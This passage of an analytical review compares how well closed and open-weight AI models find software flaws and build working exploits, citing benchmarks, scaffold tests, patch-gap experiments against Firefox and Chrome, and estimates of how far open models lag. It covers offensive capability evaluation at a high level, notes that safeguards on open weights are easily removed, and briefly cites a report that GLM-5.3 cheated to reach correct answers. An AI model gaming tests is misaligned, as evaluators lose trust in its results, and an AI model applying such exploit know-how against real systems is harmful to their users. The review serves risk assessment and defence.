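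So Opus 4.6 went from no successes in eight attempts to three in three on the same flaw. The two companies used different prompts, and three runs are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck and is good evidence that dividing up the work matters. But Vidoc Security still chose the right file in advance, and it did not report how many false alarms came from the other chunks. On two further flaws from Anthropic's list, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both models succeeded only partly. Vidoc Security sells a product for finding and repairing flaws, as do most of the testers in this dispute.

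In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the criticism by building a simple scanner that looks at every file in a program. A cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, and a second request uses the briefing to look for flaws. The reviewing model then tries to reject each finding over several rounds. It can search the rest of the program for text but cannot run code.

Fort first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, again with six models and three runs each. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. For the three models also used in the earlier test on isolated code, false alarms fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, while detections fell from nine in nine to six in nine. The scanner was evidently better at rejecting false reports, but the comparison somewhat overstates this because Fort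 counted a false alarm only when the scanner reported that particular flaw, not when it reported another nonexistent one.

At a rate of one false alarm per 18 functions, the hypothetical 10,000-function program would produce about 555 false alerts and seven real ones. A small team could check them all, though it would still be a lot of work.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest current model, which is closed but available to anyone. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began committing a fix. The team also reported a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security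 team was still investigating. All the scans and tests cost under $100 in total.

This answers much of the critics' objection, since nobody told the scanner where to look. But Fort does not say what share of the 30 to 40 findings were real, so the false-alarm rate over the whole kernel is unknown. The repeated tests on known flaws also left out the subtler OpenBSD flaw and included only one of the 15 that his company had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort chose that one because the models detected it most reliably, and he expects that the scanner would miss many of the others.

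### What AISLE's full system found

The scanner is a much simpler tool than the system AISLE sells. As evidence for the full system, Fort cites flaws it found in live projects that the projects' maintainers have confirmed. By April these included 15 in OpenSSL and more than 180 across over 30 projects. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the system matches Mythos at discovering unknown flaws, though not at writing exploits.

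His most direct comparison uses curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Fort, Mythos found one real, low-severity flaw in curl and made four other reports that turned out to be wrong. AISLE's system then searched the code and found six more flaws that received official vulnerability numbers, including the oldest ever reported in curl.

Finding new flaws after Mythos has finished searching is much better evidence than recovering a published flaw, because it shows that another system can find real flaws Mythos missed. The reason for the difference is unclear, since the model, the scaffold and the company's experience with the project all differed. AISLE had been finding flaws in curl before Mythos Preview existed. The result is also not necessarily a success for cheap models. Fort says the system runs on widely available models, and the company has used many, including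 Anthropic's.

### Tests that vary the scaffold

In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) came closer to separating the model's effect from the scaffold's. It tested models on one type of flaw, in which a web application shows a user somebody else's records because it never checks permission. The code contains no dangerous instruction that would reveal the flaw, so the model has to notice that a check is missing.

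The score, called F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a model with 80% precision and 13.9% recall has an F1 of about 24%, because F1 is low when either precision or recall is low.

GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a prompt and a basic scaffold. The best run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% using Opus 4.6, and Claude Code with newer Claude models scored 28%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported this as GLM-5.2 performing on par with leading US models. Semgrep cautioned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run.

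The scaffold had a larger effect. Semgrep's own scaffold lists the places where an application accepts requests, then directs the model to them. With it, GPT-5.5 rose from 20% to 61%, and Opus 4.8 from 28% to 53%. Semgrep did not test GLM-5.2 with it, so the results don't show whether an open-weight model would have gained as much.

The small June lead did not last. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% on the benchmark and GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%. Semgrep acknowledged that results vary from run to run and planned to repeat the GLM tests. Later in August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reported 51% for Opus 5. A two-point difference means little when results vary this much, but Opus 5's lead over the open-weight models is probably real.

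That second August report also included Mythos, which had 80% precision but found only 13.9% of the known flaws, fewer than 14 of the other 16 configurations. Semgrep concluded that it could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's in this result. Mythos was running inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep judged its findings by a different method. In the same report, the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds.

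In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in the same scaffold. They work at Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, and used the company's own scaffold. They gave the models a web application with 15 known flaws, all of which its maintainers had repaired after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models had no internet access. GPT-5.5 got 89% of the weighted score in Hacktron's scaffold and 49% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 scored 69% and GLM-5.2 scored 60% in Hacktron's scaffold, both higher than GPT-5.5 in the plainer Codex.

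But every open-weight model missed the same one of the three critical flaws. That flaw would have let an attacker take over accounts without signing in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it, and GPT-5.5 did so only in Hacktron's scaffold. Pedhapati and colleagues think a given model cannot find some flaws, whatever scaffold it runs in. Performance did not follow price or reputation, however. Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than the older Sonnet 4.6 and scored below both DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and the researchers could only guess why.

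One test covered all four combinations of model and procedure. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl compared a single long prompt with the same review procedure split into several steps, using the code of a financial application. Splitting the procedure raised the number of findings from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 12 to 17 for Gemma4, a small open-weight model running on a laptop.

| Test and measure | Stronger model, plain scaffold | Stronger model, elaborate scaffold | Weaker or open-weight model, plain scaffold | Weaker or open-weight model, elaborate scaffold |
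|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June, F1 | GPT-5.5: 20% | GPT-5.5: 61% | GLM-5.2: 39% | Not tested |
| Pedhapati and colleagues, weighted share of flaws found | GPT-5.5: 49% | GPT-5.5: 89% | Not tested | DeepSeek V4: 69% |
| Nohl, number of findings, unverified | Opus 4.6: 22 | Opus 4.6: 43 | Gemma4: 12 | Gemma4: 17 |

In Nohl's test, the gap between the two models grew from 10 findings to 26. That would suggest that a good scaffold adds to a strong model's advantage rather than replacing it. But Nohl counted raw findings, many of which may be false. Another small model, Qwen3.6, produced 49 findings with the split prompts, more than Claude, though Qwen3.6 had no single-prompt run for comparison. Claude also wrote the small models' step-by-step prompts from a description of the application's structure, so their results partly depended on a frontier model.

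Mozilla's experience is consistent with the wider gap. Aikido, another security company, reports in its blog post *Mythos vs harness* that once Mozilla's team had a scaffold that worked well, they found more bugs with each new model they put into it.

The clearest case of an open-weight model finding a new flaw with the help of an elaborate scaffold comes from Niels Provos, a security engineer who added the faulty OpenBSD code himself in 1998. He describes the scaffold in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). One copy of the model directs the investigation from a running journal and sends specialised copies to examine the code, which it doesn't read itself. A suspected flaw counts only if a test program can trigger it. This requirement filters out false alarms much more strictly than having a second model review the findings, but Semgrep warns that it also discards real flaws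 the model can't demonstrate.

The scaffold found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library when it ran on the open-weight GLM-5.1 instead of Claude. Provos kept the scaffold the same but chose a new target, so he did not show that GLM-5.1 would have found what Claude had found earlier. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for Claude, but a run cost about the same as one with Sonnet 4.6, which was $30. A smaller Qwen model could not operate the scaffold at all. Provos concludes that the model must meet a minimum level of quality, and that good open-weight models now do.

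### What a searcher needs

For fairly plain flaws like the FreeBSD one, access to Mythos Preview was probably not the bottleneck for discovery, even in April. Publicly available models found such flaws once a scaffold divided up the code, and a very cheap one found new bugs across an entire operating system kernel. The evidence is weaker for subtle flaws like the OpenBSD one. Opus 4.6, a closed model on general sale, found that flaw without a hint when given the right file and a good scaffold, but no open-weight model found it by searching the whole program in these tests.

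It is still uncertain how much better Mythos is at searching for flaws, because none of the tests ran both Mythos and an open-weight model in the same elaborate scaffold on the same large program and checked every alert. A fair comparison would also give both models the same budget, because a cheap model can make many more attempts for the same money.

The low recall of cheap models is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A company that fixes half its flaws is still exposed through the rest, and an attacker may need only one. In Semgrep's August tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7% of the known flaws, but 88.9% of the flaws it reported were real, and a run cost 17 cents. That could be enough for an attacker willing to try many targets, at least for this one type of flaw.

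Security professionals built these scaffolds, and they often picked the targets and checked the findings themselves. Their results therefore fit Fort's view that discovery depends in large part on expertise, and provide little evidence about what a novice could do. Fort and Provos have both published scaffolds, though, so other people can now use one without knowing how to build it. They would still have to turn the flaw into a working attack, and the models differ much more clearly in their ability to do that.

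## Which models can turn a flaw into a working attack?

Many software flaws, when triggered, only crash the program. An exploit has to make the program do something useful to the attacker, such as reveal a file or run the attacker's code, and modern software has layers of defences meant to stop that.

Turning a flaw into a working attack usually happens in stages. An attacker first learns to trigger the flaw on demand, then uses it to gain what specialists call a primitive, a limited power that the program should not allow, such as changing part of its memory. One primitive is rarely enough. Web browsers, for example, run websites' code in a sandbox that closes it off from the rest of the computer, and getting out may take several primitives and more than one flaw. Someone who completes every stage except the last still has no working attack. Reliability also matters, because an attacker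 may get only one try before the victim notices.

In its June review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI treated finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills. The model was clearly ahead of the trend in building exploits, but Epoch AI could not say how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The two skills overlap, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

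### Same test, different models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit building was hard enough to measure the model's ability. Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and Cheng and colleagues reported the results in May.

ExploitBench comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code. The model receives the faulty version and the repair, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. An automatic grader checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw up to running any code the attacker likes inside V8, which in a browser roughly amounts to taking over one tab. Every model had the same scaffold and 300-turn limit.

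All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further inside V8's own sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so on any of them with the standard scaffold. One other model on the public scoreboard did so on 2 with a proprietary scaffold. So better scaffolding helped a weaker model, as Fort would expect, but still left it far behind Mythos Preview.

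ExploitGym is broader. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions assembled 898 repaired flaws from V8, the core of the Linux operating system and many open-source programs. Models had two hours per flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to a full exploit. If so, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws and Opus 4.6 on under 3%. An attacker could use any flaw that works, and when exploits of other flaws are included, the totals rise to 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6, a sixfold difference between two models released about two months apart.

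Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts, which makes outright error or exaggeration there less likely.

Mythos Preview's lead over other companies' models was less obvious at first. Some people argued in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, did about as well. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion: some published scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older tests were too easy to separate the two models. On Epoch AI's combined index, the version that Anthropic's partners received was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend, compared with 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

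Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The models had eight tries to find and exploit a flaw in each of 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million, which would still be a large theft. How much a frontier model helps with building exploits therefore depends a good deal on how well the target is defended.

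### Published fixes as a starting point

Attackers don't have to discover a flaw themselves if someone else has already found and fixed it. A published fix helps them locate the flaw, and everyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Building an attack from a fix has traditionally taken experts weeks, which gave defenders time to install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of how much of the work of building such attacks its models could do.

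Six Claude models each received 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the counterpart of Chrome's V8. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic switched off the safeguards that come with the versions it sells to the public. Each model had three attempts to trigger each flaw, then three to turn a successful trigger into an exploit. An exploit counted as a success only if it read a secret from a file that the engine's restrictions block access to.

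The team repeated the exercise with 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled code. The goal was to turn an ordinary user's limited rights into full control of the machine.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: triggered the flaw (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit (of 18) | 8 | 2 |
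| Windows: triggered the flaw (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control (of 21) | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were close in their ability to trigger flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. It turned 8 of its 14 Firefox triggers into exploits, while Opus 4.8, a newer model that anyone could pay to use, turned 2 of 11. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one Firefox exploit each. None of the public models took over Windows, though in several attempts Opus 4.8 had most of the pieces it needed and failed to combine them.

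Mythos Preview was also fast and fairly cheap. It produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users in a release. The eight Windows attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one.

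Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise could now turn a flaw into a working attack. Their evidence is good on cost but weaker on expertise, because Anthropic's specialists prepared the test machines, tools and grading, and no novice took part. The tasks also covered only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used the engine by itself, outside the browser and its other protections, and the Windows attacks assumed the attacker could already run programs on the machine.

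For this step, though, frontier access looked like the bottleneck in June. When only the model changed, most of the exploits disappeared. The study tested only Anthropic models, so it showed that the company's older and public models were poor substitutes, but not whether another developer's model would be a better one.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

In July, even the best open-weight model still seemed unable to turn a flaw into a working attack. CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 did not reach full code execution on any of the 41 V8 flaws, while the top closed models averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

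Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench again, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). These rates look low beside the 21 of 41 flaws in May because the May figure counted a flaw if any of several attempts worked, while the September figures count every attempt separately.

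A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. The models' true success rates could also differ by a few percentage points in either direction, particularly since repeated attempts on one flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The totals also don't show whether the two models succeeded on the same flaws, or on the same number of them. Even so, an open-weight model had gone from no complete exploits to about the rate of the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected this to take six to twelve months, but it took about three.

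Anthropic's internal test of taking control of compiled programs showed a similar pattern, with lower success rates. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos and 0% for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference between four successes and six is too small to show that Mythos is better than GLM-5.3. The zeros for the other open-weight models suggest that in September the ability had spread to GLM-5.3 but not to open-weight models in general, although one model that anyone can download is enough to make the ability widely available.

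Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated test environments. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. In another test, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and it built an exploit that combined them. This took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention. The researchers were skilled and knew what to ask for, so we can infer little from the 20 minutes about how a beginner would fare.

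Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with little loss of ability, so these results are a fair guide to what an attacker could get from GLM-5.3.

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 launched in August, so the two assessments are consistent. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival in AI, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

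### Longer attacks

GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind when the task is a whole attack on a network rather than one exploit. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran it on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and it refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. The exact difference therefore means little, but the choice of scenarios alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide.

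In an older result reported by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview fully completed 29.2% of its runs on the same family of tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once on 23% of its scenarios, so its share of successful runs can't exceed 23% if every scenario had the same number of runs. Unless Irregular has made the scenarios harder since the spring, GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks, though the two match at building exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the same unevenness in GLM-5.2, which lagged further behind closed models on whole-network attacks than on narrow tasks.

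Someone who plans an intrusion themselves and needs an exploit for one step has a free substitute for Mythos Preview. On this evidence, a current frontier model would still be much better for someone who wants to give a model a target and wait for the result.

### Six Firefox releases

All of the September tests used flaws or environments that the testers had selected. A later experiment at Epoch AI came closer to a real attacker's situation. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team tried to attack the current versions of Firefox and Chrome with GLM-5.3.

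The experiment relied on an early part of the patch gap. Firefox is open-source, so Mozilla's fixes can appear in the public code before the release that delivers them to users. Until that release, even users who install every update immediately are exposed. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, the team gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to work on each release, with only the information that was public on the day it came out. An attempt succeeded if GLM-5.3 produced a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

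GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing once everything was ready, but the team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation or get it from someone who had already done it. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

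Similar attempts on Chrome all failed, after the team had spent around $100,000 on computing.

The $1,000 figure for Firefox isn't comparable to the $100,000 figure for Chrome because it leaves out the cost of preparation. Total spending on the two browsers was about the same. The model and general approach were also the same, so the difference in results probably comes from the browsers themselves.

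The Firefox attempts suggest that a published fix can give an attacker a way in, but that the steps after that are the hard part. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix to work out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past those protections. With Chrome, GLM-5.3 never completed the attack chain.

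This agrees with the earlier results on Chrome. ExploitBench's tests stop at control of V8, which GLM-5.3 achieves in about one attempt in eight. Taking over the rest of the computer requires defeating further defences. Anthropic's $20.40 exploit suggests that a model can combine flaws cheaply when it already has all the ones it needs. The Epoch AI team had no ready-made second flaw for Chrome, and GLM-5.3 may have failed because it couldn't find one. This explanation is inferred from two quite different experiments, neither of which was designed to test it.

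The six Firefox successes are also less independent than they look, because one unpublished flaw had left several releases open to attacks using flaws revealed by published fixes. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the release of 27 October. The researchers expect the repair to make later attacks of this kind more difficult. Someone repeating the experiment in November would have to find another unpublished flaw.

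Ament and colleagues do not treat the failure on Chrome as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Better instructions or a stronger model might have been enough, and they point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model due in early November with better early scores. More importantly, the experiment has no comparison with a frontier model such as Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 could break the same versions of Chrome, access to it would still be the bottleneck for attacking Chrome's users, but not Firefox's, because attackers of Firefox already had a good enough alternative in September. If Mythos 5 also failed, Chrome's defences would be the bottleneck for everyone.

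Ament and colleagues mainly urge defenders to shorten the gap, which would reduce the risk from every model. They suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, getting them to users faster, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, which may not be often enough against an attack that takes 12 to 48 hours to build.

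### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments included a security team watching for odd behaviour, cutting off suspicious connections or changing passwords during the attack. AISI concluded from its own simulated networks that Mythos Preview can break into weakly secured systems, and left networks with active monitoring and real-time response to future work. Active defence should hinder a model that needs many attempts more than one that succeeds on its first. If so, laboratory success rates make GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview look more alike than they would be against a good defender, but nobody has published a test of this.

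Most of the tests also leave out the work before and after the exploit. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate costs. The Epoch AI experiment went further than most because its web page both read the file and sent it away, but nobody had to persuade a real person to visit the page.

Another problem is that part of any model's score on ExploitBench and ExploitGym may be recall, because both consist of old, repaired flaws, some with published exploits. In Irregular's separate tests of finding flaws, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The Firefox experiment deserves extra weight because its six releases came out after GLM-5.3 did, so the model could not have seen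 those versions in training.

Anthropic produced most of the direct comparisons, and different results have suited it at different times. In the spring, a large lead for Mythos Preview supported the decision to restrict it and advertised the company's work. In September, a small lead over GLM-5.3 supported the case against releasing the weights of such models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing and calling for regulation at the time. Still, a company gains little commercially by announcing that a free product nearly matches one it sells at a high price, and CAISI and Epoch AI, neither of which sells a model, reached compatible conclusions.

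Z.ai's figures need the same caution. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Epoch AI had already judged in June that the best models were so close to CyberGym's ceiling that the test could hardly distinguish between them. On the exploit tests, which left more room for models to differ, Z.ai itself reported that GLM-5.3 scored well behind Mythos 5.

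A cheap exploit also matters less to some attackers than these comparisons suggest. Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task, but that an agent able to help with many tasks at once could transform it.

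## How long openly available models take to catch up

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, roughly matched the closed model Mythos Preview at building exploits about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That interval is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If access to a closed model is the bottleneck for a harm, restricting access can help for roughly as long as the lag.

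Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and subtracting the release dates. The scores rarely match exactly, so the lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of ability, on which the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

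A lag measured this way is the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched, but people planning defences want to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. The two figures are the same only if open and closed models both improve at a steady pace.

### AISI's July study

The most detailed public measurement of the lag in hacking capabilities is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the leading open-weight model.

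The first part used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled code, and cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

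The second part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours for it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking.

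AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shortened. But the new figures come from only two models, and AISI did not publish the earlier tests, so outsiders can't check how similar the two sets of measurements were.

AISI trusts its results on the narrow tasks more than those on the network, because it has many tasks and only a few networks. GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan, and AISI can't tell which. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task.

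### Four months or seven

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 also implies a lag of four months for hacking. In overall ability the closest match was GPT-5.2, six months older. CAISI used item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

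where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. On CAISI's charts, every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points better would succeed about 91% of the time.

This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. But it gives each model a single level of ability, so the stronger of two models is expected to do better on every task. AISI's two different lags for GLM-5.2 suggest that this is a simplification.

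Estimates for AI in general are among the shortest. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May estimate covers the best open-weight models since January and puts the average gap at 8 index points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a gap in points does not convert neatly into months. Kimi K2.6 was also more than four months behind by both counting methods above. The average probably depends a good deal on how analysts handle uncertain scores and the gaps between releases.

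Epoch AI's estimate is longer for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Another group of researchers measured models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. Ten professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. The group put GLM-5, Z.ai's model from February, 5.7 months behind, according to a newsletter summary reposted by 4o4-ai.

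| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Study summarised by 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
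| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |

The lag depends partly on the task. Open-weight models tend to catch up sooner on short, well-defined problems than on long ones. In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

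The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. GLM-5.3's weights came out two weeks after its announcement, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Counting from the day a developer first has a closed model to the day anyone can download its equal gives a longer lag than comparing announcements.

Large jumps at the frontier can also make a small difference in ability look like a long delay. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February. GLM-5.3 is four months behind on a test where it equals Mythos Preview, but if it falls slightly short, the nearest earlier match may be a February model, putting it more than six months behind. This may be why CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is, though their tests also differ.

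### Kimi K3 and after

AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The first evidence, a joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), suggested that they had not. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

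Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two best publicly released closed models completed it six and seven times. It had therefore caught up in being able to complete the attack, but not in doing so reliably. An attacker who can easily retry may not need that reliability. The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall rating of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The leading US models averaged 76% on that test, more than twice Kimi K3's score, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

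Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3. A forecast based on the Kimi K3 result would probably have been much too late in predicting when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Progress on long attacks was slower. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 follow a pattern of improvement that had begun in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older.

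Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in April that people were wrong to treat the lag as fixed. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in overall ability, but thought they could stay fairly close in narrow areas that depend on programming, because developers can learn a lot from public code. GLM-5.3's exploit results support his forecast for these narrow areas, but it is still unclear whether the overall gap will widen.

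The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). If other companies did the same, open-weight models could stay close to the frontier in general ability but fall behind in hacking, at least until users trained that skill back in. Governments may also restrict releases. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and suspects that the period of frequent, highly capable releases is ending.

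### When a matching score misleads

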